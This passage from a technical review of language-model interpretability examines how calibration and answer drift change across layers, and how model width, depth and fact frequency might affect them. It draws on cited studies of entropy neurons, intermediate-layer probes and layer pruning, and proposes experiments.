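A probe may detect in a middle layer that an answer is probably wrong, but that information helps users only if it lowers the confidence the model outputs. Suppose a model would answer "Warsaw" with 95% confidence if it stopped at layer 28, but gives the same answer with 70% confidence at the last layer. If it is right on 70% of such questions, the layers after 28 have improved its calibration without changing its answers. Several studies since 2024 have looked for such changes, mostly in models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

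### A correction in the last few layers

*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) tested four models with between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. It applied the logit lens to every layer at the position where the model chooses a letter from A to D, and recorded accuracy, ECE and maximum calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin. All four models have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31 here.

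| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |
| Mistral 7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |

In each model, calibration gets worse and then improves in the last three or four layers, while accuracy hardly changes. Joshi and colleagues call this improvement a confidence correction phase, in which the network reduces temporary overconfidence after its answer has settled. The description fits Llama 2 less well, because its calibration error rises while its accuracy is still rising.

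Since the models all have the same number of layers, the results do not show how many layers the phase would take up in a deeper network. In an 80-layer model, it might be the last three layers or the last eight, a tenth of the network.

The phase is also hard to see outside MMLU. On tests of grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions, Phi-2's accuracy kept rising until about layer 28, so any fall in calibration error on those tests could come partly from better answers.

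To find out what changes during the correction, Joshi and colleagues averaged the directions in which the last three layers of Phi-2 move the residual stream:

$$\hat{c} = \tfrac{1}{3}(c_{29} + c_{30} + c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|},$$

where $A_i$ is the vector after layer $i$. They then added a small multiple of $\hat{c}$ to the residual stream while the model was running. Both measures of calibration error fell, and accuracy did not suffer. They had calculated the direction from humanities questions, but it also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA. The same recipe gave no consistent improvement in the other three models.

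Even in Phi-2, this direction may not be specific to calibration. It is the average of what the last three layers do, so adding it earlier may just apply part of their effect in advance. Adding almost any long vector could also lower confidence, because the network rescales the residual stream before its output step, which would shrink everything else in the stream. A random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison, but Joshi and colleagues do not report one.

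### How entropy neurons lower confidence

Some neurons do work through this rescaling. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied them in the last feed-forward network of several models. A neuron here is one entry in the network's internal vector, and it adds a multiple of its own fixed output vector to the residual stream. The neurons in question have unusually long output vectors that hardly favour any token. They are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. They work as follows:

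1. The output matrix $W_U$ almost ignores certain directions. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions have nearly no effect on any token's score.
2. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely in these directions, so it makes the vector longer without raising or lowering particular tokens.
3. LayerNorm then scales the vector to a standard length. Because more of that length now lies in the ignored directions, the part that determines the scores gets smaller.
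4. All the scores shrink by about the same factor. The softmax function turns them into more even probabilities, and the top token stays on top with less confidence.

To put this in a formula, let $u$ be the vector without the neuron's contribution, and let the neuron add $s$ times a direction $n$ of length 1, at right angles to $u$, which the output matrix ignores. Leaving aside constants and the centring that LayerNorm also performs, the scores become

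$$W_U\,\frac{u + s\,n}{\|u + s\,n\|} \approx \frac{1}{T}\; W_U\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}, \qquad T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{s^2}{\|u\|^2}}.$$

The neuron therefore acts like the temperature that researchers use to correct overconfident models, except that the network can set it separately for every token. If "Warsaw" has a score of 4, "Paris" has 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "Warsaw" is 88%. A temperature of $T = 2$ halves the scores to 2 and 1, which lowers the probability to 73%.

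Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by fixing a neuron's activity at its average and measuring how much the model's prediction loss changed. They did this once with LayerNorm's scale free to vary and once with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the scale constant made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

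One of these six neurons slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. For example, it was active when GPT-2 read "Mes" and wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow. The neuron also makes the model much less certain even when a text repeats itself and the next word is easy to predict. Holding the neuron's activity down during a repeated passage reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%.

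Researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, which range from roughly 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The experiments used ordinary web text, so they do not show how much these neurons contribute to calibration on factual questions.

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure the role of the ignored directions by deleting the weakest 5%, 10% and 15% of directions from Phi-2's output matrix. Accuracy stayed about the same, and ECE rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others, which they take as a sign that these directions contribute little to calibration. But we can learn little about entropy neurons from this test, because these neurons lengthen the vector before it reaches the output matrix, and deleting directions that the matrix already ignores doesn't remove that effect.

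### Better signals before the last layer

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, found that a model's final output gives the best-calibrated confidence in English, as expected if the last layers correct confidence, but not in most other languages. They tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU in English and in human translations into 14 other languages. At each layer, they compared the probability of the model's eventual answer with whether that answer was right.

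In Llama 3.1 8B, calibration in English improved steadily up to the last layer. For many other languages, it was best at layer 24 or later, out of 32, and then got worse before the output. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in English because most of the training was in English.

The English result doesn't quite match the correction phase, since calibration in a closely related model first got worse on English MMLU. One possible reason is that Joshi and colleagues measured each layer's calibration on that layer's most probable answer. When this differs from the last layer's answer, the earlier layer has higher confidence in its own answer than in the last layer's, so their method shows more overconfidence.

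The next table compares the last layer with the single earlier layer that had the lowest average ECE on a separate set of questions. Belebele is a reading test in 122 language variants, and Aya is a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters.

| Model and test | ECE, last and earlier layer | Brier score, last and earlier | AUROC, last and earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, translated MMLU | 0.22 and 0.14 | 0.230 and 0.228 | 0.64 and 0.71 |
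| Llama 3.1 8B, Belebele | 0.18 and 0.14 | 0.204 and 0.183 | 0.69 and 0.71 |
| Aya 8B, translated MMLU | 0.24 and 0.18 | 0.305 and 0.271 | 0.68 and 0.67 |
| Aya 8B, Belebele | 0.157 and 0.154 | 0.191 and 0.201 | 0.73 and 0.67 |

ECE improves in every row, but the other measures do not always improve with it. The earlier layer also separates right answers from wrong ones better in Llama, but in Aya it separates them slightly worse on one test and clearly worse on the other.

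The ECE values also look unreliable. By the usual definitions, ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score. For Mistral 7B in Bengali, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.12, whose square root is only about 0.35. At least one of the two must use a different calculation, perhaps one that gives too much weight to bins with few answers. The Brier scores and AUROC are probably more reliable.

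An intermediate layer can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On maths problems in Bengali, Llama 3.1 8B was right 18% of the time, and by one measure its ECE was 0.66 at the last layer and 0.02 at layer 23. If almost all of the error at the last layer is overconfidence, the model's average confidence there was near 84%. Confidence that rises from close to zero to 84% has to pass 18% on the way, and at that point it will look well calibrated even if it is the same for every answer.

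*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* looks for the signal with trained probes instead of the lens. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that predicts news events, usually with articles in the prompt. Probes at all 36 layers were trained to predict whether a forecast would turn out to be right. They separated right forecasts from wrong ones best in layers 19 to 24, at 53% to 67% of the depth, and did almost as well at the end of the prompt as after the model had finished reasoning.

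The best of these probes, at layer 21, had an ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the model's stated confidence. But the two separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe may be better calibrated because it was trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Shen's fitted curve similarly corrected stated confidence without using any internal layer.

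The evidence of unused information is stronger for two other models in the study. In GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion total parameters, a probe at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded forecasts in which the model had written a probability while reasoning. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage that remained after a similar check could be due to chance.

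### How both findings can hold

The last layers can improve calibration and still lose information about which answers are wrong, because calibration and discrimination are separate properties. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives the same answers at both layers.

| Layer | Higher confidence | Lower confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 95% on 60 answers (48 right) | 85% on 40 answers (12 right) | 0.31 | 0.75 |
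| Last | 65% on 60 answers (39 right) | 52.5% on 40 answers (21 right) | 0 | 0.56 |

The intermediate layer is far too confident, but its lower-confidence answers are mostly wrong, so a user could learn to distrust them. The last layer is perfectly calibrated, but its lower-confidence answers are only slightly more likely to be wrong than its higher-confidence ones.

For discrimination to fall like this, something has to change the order of the answers by confidence, such as a correction that depends more on a question's wording or language than on whether the answer is right. Lowering every confidence in the same way, as a single temperature roughly does, would leave the order much the same. No one has shown that the order changes in this way during the correction phase. Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration at each layer but not discrimination, and the multilingual results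 show a loss of discrimination in Llama but not in Aya.

Information that is missing from the output may also still be present in the last layer's vector. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state its confidence $p$ with a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

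$$q\,(2p - p^2) - (1-q)\,p^2 = 2qp - p^2,$$

which is highest when $p = q$, so honest confidence pays best. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05, while accuracy hardly changed. Before training, the logit lens showed high confidence in the final layers for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, the late layers steered many wrong answers towards low confidence. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had a usable signal and learned to express it. This is plausible, because the training changed the model's internal representations very little, but it could also have strengthened a signal that was weak to begin with.

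### Do these phases change with model size?

No study appears to have tracked the correction phase, or the strength of entropy neurons, across several sizes of one model family. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia but did not compare how strongly the neurons act at each size. The forecasting study used 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models from the same developer but trained its probes only on the smaller one.

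The closest comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in the multilingual study. In the 70B model, Zhou and colleagues again found the lowest calibration error before the last layer. The table compares the last layer with an average over layers they selected separately for each language.

| Llama 3.1, translated MMLU | ECE, last and selected layers | Brier score, last and selected | AUROC, last and selected |
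|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.22 and 0.06 | 0.23 and 0.21 | 0.64 and 0.73 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.24 and 0.06 | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.65 and 0.79 |

At the last layer, the larger model's confidence is hardly any better than the smaller one's. Its earlier layers contain a better signal, and using them raises AUROC by 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the smaller model. This suggests that larger models still lose some of this signal before the output, at least when most of the questions are not in English. However, two sizes cannot establish a trend, and the researchers rounded the larger model's weights to 4 bits.

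It is harder to say whether the position of the useful layers changes with model size. For five European languages in the 70-billion-parameter model, the selected layers all lie between 71 and 80, roughly the last tenth of the network. But all five lists include layer 80, which seems to be the last layer by the study's numbering. If so, it could not have met the requirement that selected layers be better calibrated than the last one.

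*HyperLens* (Lu, Fan and Xu, 2026) covers more sizes but measures only confidence. Its method takes the vector from an intermediate layer, runs it through a few of the model's last layers, and applies the output step. In eight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, confidence rose steadily through the later layers, and usually more slowly on harder tasks. The paper adds up the missing confidence, $1 - C_k$, over these layers, so a larger total means that confidence stays low for longer. On easy science questions, the totals for Qwen2.5 were 6.1 at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.6 at 3 billion, 2.1 at 7 billion and 2.6 at 32 billion. The smallest model has the largest total, but there is no clear trend among the others, and the totals also depend on how many layers each model has.

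Confidence that rises early is not necessarily justified. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B further on tasks of intermediate difficulty, its confidence rose sooner, but its accuracy on easy maths problems fell from 52% to 24%. HyperLens could also easily miss a correction phase, because for most of the models it ran every vector through the last five layers. Those layers include the three or four in which Joshi and colleagues saw confidence being corrected, so each reading would already contain the correction.

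## Why might the behaviour of layers change as models grow?

Larger models usually have wider vectors and more layers, and the facts they still get wrong are usually rarer. Each of these differences could affect drift across layers, where a right answer in an earlier layer is lost before the output. Existing measurements don't distinguish between these possible explanations, but experiments could, because the explanations make different predictions.

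### Wider vectors and less interference

At most $d$ directions can all be at right angles to one another in a $d$-dimensional space. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions. It therefore stores features in overlapping directions (superposition), and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference could raise the score of a wrong answer at any layer.

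The size of a typical overlap follows from a short calculation. Take two random vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, and turn the coordinate system so that $u$ points along the first axis. Their overlap is then just the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of $v$'s coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u \cdot v)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[v_1^2\bigr] = \frac{1}{d}.$$

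A typical overlap is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for Llama 3.2 1B (width 2,048) and 0.014 for LLaMA-2 13B (width 5,120). Arranging the vectors carefully cannot reduce the overlap much, because the largest overlap among $n$ vectors of length 1 is at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$, which approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

Liu, Liu and Gore infer from DeepMind's Chinchilla models that parameter count grows roughly as width to the power 2.52. The exponent is above 2 because wider models are usually deeper too. A model with ten times as many parameters is therefore $10^{1/2.52} \approx 2.5$ times as wide and has $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.6$ times less overlap.

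Even this modest reduction could prevent many errors. Suppose the right answer scores 0.04 higher than a wrong one, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1, and a single random overlap raises or lowers the wrong answer's score. If the overlaps follow a normal distribution, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one about 3.5% of the time at width 2,048 but only 0.2% at width 5,120. If this interference is how models lose right answers, drift should become much rarer in wider models, while adding layers of the same width should not reduce the interference.

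Liu, Liu and Gore studied superposition by training small networks to compress up to 10,240 features into a narrow vector and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the most frequent features when the training settings discouraged superposition, but represented all of them when the settings encouraged it. In the latter case, the error fell roughly as $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the vector, for many different frequency distributions. Rare features overlapped more than frequent ones, which fits language models' tendency to fail on rare facts first.

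In released models from four families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between token vectors in the output matrix fell roughly as $1/d$. This supports the geometric argument, but the output matrix represents tokens, and facts in the middle layers may be arranged differently. Overlap should fall by about a quarter between 3 and 13 billion parameters, yet the loss of probe accuracy in the late layers showed no clear trend over that range. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because probe accuracy depends on much besides interference.

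Interference also cannot explain all drift. When a model names Elon Musk instead of Elon Ganor, the likely cause is an association it learned from its training data, and a wider network may learn that association better. If interference is what mainly shrinks with size, larger models should give fewer wrong answers that are unrelated to the right answer, and a larger share of their remaining errors should be closely associated with it.

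### From overlap to a recall curve

Smith and colleagues use the same geometry to motivate their S-shaped curve for recall, which combines model size with the number of scholarly works on a topic. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reading out a fact gives its own signal plus interference of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions available for facts.
2. The signal grows as a power of the fact's frequency, $f^b$.
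3. The model recalls the fact if its signal exceeds the interference, so $f^b > 1/\sqrt{n}$.
4. Within a topic that has $S$ works, the $k$-th most frequent fact has a frequency proportional to $S^{\delta} k^{-a}$. The model therefore recalls all facts up to a certain rank.
5. The number of available dimensions grows as a power of the parameter count, $P^g$. The share of the topic's facts that the model recalls is then

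$$Q \propto P^{\,g/(2ab)}\, S^{\,\delta/a}.$$

6. A logistic function converts $\log Q$ into a quality score between 0 and 1.

Only the $1/\sqrt{n}$ comes from geometry, and Smith and colleagues describe even that as a rough summary. They assume the power laws for signal strength, available dimensions and topic coverage, and they cannot test these separately with their data because the fit gives only combined exponents. They measured $a$ at about 1.23 on a public hierarchy of 65,026 scholarly concepts. The logistic function is a convenient choice, needed because $Q$ can exceed 1 for large models.

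The good fit is therefore only weak evidence that interference limits recall. If we take $n$ to be the model's width, then $g$ is about 0.40, and a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the number of recalled facts by 1.45 when $b = 1$ and by 2.1 when $b = 0.5$. The data don't determine $b$, so the theory could fit a wide range of growth rates.

Interference also depends on how many facts are active at once, with $k$ unrelated facts adding up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If a model with ten times the parameters stored ten times as many facts and they all interfered, the total interference would double, because the width grows only 2.5 times. For interference to fall with size, a prompt about Marie Curie must leave most other facts inactive. This seems plausible, but the recall curve does not test it.

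### Smaller steps per layer

A deeper network can also spread the same change over more layers. In a toy model, each of $L$ layers adds an update of length 1 to the residual stream, and the updates are uncorrelated and so nearly at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream's final length is about $\sqrt{L}$, ignoring the starting vector. The last update is therefore about $1/\sqrt{L}$ of that length, but the last quarter of the layers together add a vector of length about $\sqrt{L/4}$, which is half the final length at any depth.

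| Layers | Last update relative to final length | Rotation by the last layer | Rotation by the last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 14° | 30° |
| 32 | 0.18 | 10° | 30° |
| 80 | 0.11 | 6° | 30° |

The toy model predicts that drift looks the same when plotted against relative depth, but is more gradual from layer to layer in deeper models. If "Warsaw" loses 40 percentage points of probability over the last quarter of the network, it loses 10 points per layer in a 16-layer model and 2 points per layer in an 80-layer one. A method that detects large changes between neighbouring layers would find less drift in the deeper model, although the total loss is the same. Removing a single layer from the deeper model would also recover less of the lost probability.

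The stream grows in an untrained network as it does in the toy model. Nearly all current language models use Pre-LN, a design in which each module normalizes its input but not the output it adds to the stream. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that in an untrained Pre-LN network, the variance of the stream's entries, which is proportional to the stream's squared length, grows linearly with the number of layers.

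*Peri-LN* (2025) finds that variance grows linearly through the layers at the start of training but can later grow exponentially. The toy model's prediction would then fail. If every layer increased the squared length by 5%, the last update would have a relative size of 0.22 however many layers the model had. The last quarter of the layers, however, would supply 0.42 of the final length in a 16-layer model and 0.79 in an 80-layer one. The late layers as a group would therefore have more influence in deeper models.

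Measurements on trained models fit neither version exactly. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The relative size stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models of different depths. In all of them, the first and last layers rotated the vector by large angles. The average rotation by a middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to depth, so doubling the depth about halved it, whereas the toy model predicts a reduction of only 29%. Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, much as the toy model assumes. Patrawala and colleagues found a cosine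 of about −0.2 between neighbouring updates, which would shorten the stream by about a quarter but leave the last quarter's share at one half.

If uncorrelated steps shrink as $1/L$, their combined effect shrinks too. The rotation across a quarter of the layers would then fall by 29% each time the depth doubled, so total drift could fall as well as drift per layer. However, even weakly correlated updates may share a small common direction, and the parts along that direction add up without cancelling. Whether deeper models drift less would then depend on whether the common direction favours right or wrong answers.

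### Why deep layers change so little

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute weak deep layers to Pre-LN, which normalizes the residual stream before each layer's computation. The stream grows in magnitude with depth, so normalization divides it by a larger number, and a given change in the stream has less effect on what the next layer adds. Deep layers therefore pass most changes on almost unaltered.

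Removing one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek models showed that many deep layers made little difference to accuracy on the MMLU exam questions. Larger models had more layers that could be removed without a large drop in accuracy. In the final third of LLaMA-2 13B, neighbouring layers had almost identical representations.

A controlled comparison by Sun and colleagues supports the role of normalization. They trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized the stream. In the model that normalized before each module (Pre-LN), removing most layers after the first had a negligible effect. In the model that normalized after each module (Post-LN), the deeper layers mattered more than the early ones. Small models can therefore have weak deep layers too, although larger models may have more of them.

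The mathematical argument is less conclusive. It best explains near-inactive deep layers if variance grows exponentially with depth, but the analysis gives exponential growth only as an upper limit. In the paper's formula, each layer multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma$. This multiplier gets closer to 1 as $\sigma$ rises, so the formula, taken literally, makes variance grow with the square of depth.

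### Refinement or new computation?

Extra layers could let a model carry out longer chains of computation or do the same work in finer steps. Csordás and colleagues found more evidence for finer steps. When they skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the computations in later layers changed little and predictions for later tokens hardly changed, although the prediction for the current token did. The logit lens's predictions also moved rapidly towards the final output from about the middle of the network onwards. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the next token.

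They then trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of Qwen2.5 14B from those of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as we would expect if the larger model spreads a similar process over more layers. If so, drift should occur at a similar relative depth in both models. But a linear map can match the general organisation of two networks even if they handle a particular fact differently.

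Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the transition to refinement in models of more sizes. One of their measures is the depth at which layers switch from mostly cancelling what is in the residual stream to strengthening it. Another is the depth at which the difference between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum. The table gives the relative depths for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings.

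| Parameters | Layers | Start of strengthening | Logit lens halfway to final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Strengthening starts between 58% and 69% of the way through the layers, with no steady trend as models grow. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters are especially useful to compare because both have 28 layers, so the larger one is wider but no deeper. Strengthening starts at almost the same layer in both, but the lens's output approaches the final output four layers later in the wider model. The extra width could cause this delay, or the lens may work less well on the wider model's middle layers.

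The lens measure is also unstable. In a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a reasoning model's outputs, the measured transition occurs at 7% of the depth on school maths problems and at 75% on HellaSwag. Because of this instability, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a difference of a few layers may mean little.

### What happens when researchers remove layers

If late layers often replaced right answers with wrong ones, removing those layers should raise accuracy. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, then briefly trained the models to repair the damage. As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing.

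| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

The flat stretch in accuracy suggests that the removed layers had turned few wrong answers right or right answers wrong on these questions, or that the two effects roughly cancelled. Larger and deeper models generally tolerated more removal. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have had less redundancy because they trained on more data for their size, or that deeper models can do without more layers. However, the gap between the Llama 2 and Qwen families is too large to attribute to size.

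MMLU also gives the model four options, so it does not have to produce a name from memory. Unlike MMLU scores, prediction loss worsened steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed layers, and removing any layers hurt performance on reasoning tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes that shallow layers matter most for retrieval, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating text. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines how much of the lost reasoning ability further training can restore. A layer that seems redundant on multiple-choice questions may therefore still matter when a model writes an answer.

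A small update can also have large effects because later layers can amplify it, which Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) call a snowball effect in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. They found that removing layer 16 of an OLMo model lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets, even though that layer barely changes the direction of the vector.

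Across three models, ranking 28 middle layers by how much they changed the vector was hardly better than chance at predicting each layer's exact rank by effect on accuracy. The predicted rank was wrong 93.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for random ranks. This is a strict test, because a rank that is off by one place counts as wrong. Still, smaller changes per layer in a deeper network do not establish that its layers matter less, or that an early error will do less damage.

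The effect of a layer also depends on the task. Removing one late block from Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a set of maths problems but lowered it by about 6% on a set of programming problems. A method for reducing drift therefore needs to be tested on factual recall itself.

### Errors that average out and errors that remain

If many layers do similar work, a deeper network may benefit from averaging. Suppose each of $L$ layers makes its own estimate of the answer, with an error $e_i$, and the network averages the estimates. Let $A$ be the average squared error of one layer and $C$ the average product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of the average is then

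$$C + \frac{A-C}{L}.$$

$C$ is the part of the error that the layers share, and extra layers cannot remove it. The rest shrinks as $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With $C = 0.10$ and $A - C = 0.40$, the total error is 0.125 for 16 layers and 0.105 for 80.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, derived this decomposition for a simplified transformer that had to find the two most relevant examples in its context and average their labels. As they added layers, the error fell roughly as $1/L$ towards a plateau, and the measured $C$ and $A-C$ settled at constants. Their network copies information from its context rather than recalling stored facts, and its layers are designed to act as parallel predictors. The result therefore shows that averaging can produce this pattern, but not that factual recall works this way.

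The evidence from language models is less direct. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted the prediction losses of Chinchilla models with separate terms for width, depth and training data:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_d}{d^{\,0.98}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\,1.2}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\,0.30}} + \text{constant},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. The depth exponent has a standard error of 0.3, so it is compatible with the value of 1 that averaging predicts. In their small test networks, following a smooth path in ever finer steps gave an exponent of about 3 after full training. Averaging is therefore a better match than smooth refinement, although Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues say that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

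The depth exponent is uncertain. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, almost ten standard deviations below the main estimate of 1.2. Depth and width also rise together in these models, which makes their effects hard to separate. And the formula describes average prediction loss, which could fall without a change in how often a model loses a stored fact.

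Averaging does not require every layer to do the same job. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the causal tracing of the Space Needle prompt in Pythia 12B and found two groups of layers, which correspond to the retrieval and extraction stages of the standard account. A deeper model could have more layers in each group. The stages would then keep their relative depths, and random errors within each stage would partly cancel.

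Extra layers should help errors cancel if some layers happen to favour "Paris" and others "Rome" over "Warsaw", but they will not help if nearly all the late layers favour "Paris" because the training data link Curie to Paris more often. Drift in deeper models should therefore come mainly from shared errors and be less erratic, with the same wrong answer becoming more likely over many layers.

### Different facts, same mechanism

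Average drift can change as models grow even if each fact passes through the layers as before. Larger models recall more of the common facts, so rare facts make up more of their errors. A model may never retrieve a rare fact, so there is no right answer to lose in the late layers.

In this invented example, each of the two models loses the right answer late in 60% of its errors on common facts and 10% of its errors on rare ones.

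| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 100 common facts | 50 | 5 |
| Right answer lost late | 30 | 3 |
| Errors on 100 rare facts | 90 | 60 |
| Right answer lost late | 9 | 6 |
| Late losses as a share of all errors | 28% | 14% |

The share of errors caused by late losses halves, although the mechanism is unchanged. The share could also rise with size if more common associations often displace rare facts in the late layers.

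The fitted recall curve gives a rough idea of how much the mix of errors could change as models grow. Suppose a test has equal numbers of references on two topics, one with a million works and one with a thousand, and we use one minus the quality score as a proxy for the error rate. The topic with a thousand works would account for 55% of the errors of an 8-billion-parameter model and 72% of the errors of a 405-billion-parameter model.

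Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall less-cited papers also fits this explanation. They could not match about 10% of the candidate papers to a citation record, and these were disproportionately obscure, so citations may decline more steeply with model size than they measured. But their result concerns papers that models recalled correctly, so it does not show how the right answer moves through the layers when a model fails to recall a rare fact.

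Researchers could test this explanation by comparing models on equally frequent facts and sorting the errors by whether the right answer ranked first at any earlier layer. If the difference between small and large models disappeared, the mix of facts would explain it. Comparing only facts that both models recall would better measure how the layers process a successful answer, but it would leave out the errors that drift is supposed to explain.

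### Varying width and depth separately

Ordinary model families grow in both dimensions, so the most useful experiment would change one at a time. The explanations would then lead to different predictions for equally frequent facts.

| Explanation | Wider, same depth | Deeper, same width |
|---|---|---|
| Less interference | Fewer accidental wrong answers | Little change in interference |
| Smaller steps | Little change in step size | More gradual drift, similar total |
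| Averaging | Little change from averaging | Less random drift, shared errors remain |
| Different facts | No change once frequency and outcome are matched | No change once frequency and outcome are matched |

Comparing two models with the same number of parameters could separate some of these effects. By the formula $N \approx 12Ld^2$, a model with 64 layers of width 1,024 and one with 16 layers of width 2,048 both have about 805 million parameters outside the embeddings. Typical overlap is 0.031 in the deep, narrow model and 0.022 in the shallow, wide one. The deep model should lose more right answers if interference causes most drift, and fewer if independent errors in the layers cause most of it. If depth only makes the steps smaller, the totals should be similar.

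Researchers could train both models on the same text, with invented facts added at known frequencies, and repeat the training from several random starting points. A wrong answer that recurs across runs would suggest a strong association in the data, since accidental overlaps should favour different wrong answers in different runs. To separate the effect of step size from that of depth, researchers could keep the shape fixed and use LayerNorm Scaling, which Sun and colleagues proposed as a remedy for weak deep layers. It multiplies the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which slows the growth of the residual stream.

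Some released models already allow partial tests, such as the two Qwen2.5 models with 28 layers. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B are another useful pair because they were trained on the same data, and the 1B model is wider but has fewer layers.

These tests would still leave us uncertain about the largest models. Liu, Liu and Gore expect limits from depth to become important above 70 billion parameters, because they think models beyond that size grow mainly in depth. But from 70 to 405 billion parameters, Llama 3 doubles in width while its number of layers grows by a factor of only 1.6, so less interference could still explain any change in its layers.
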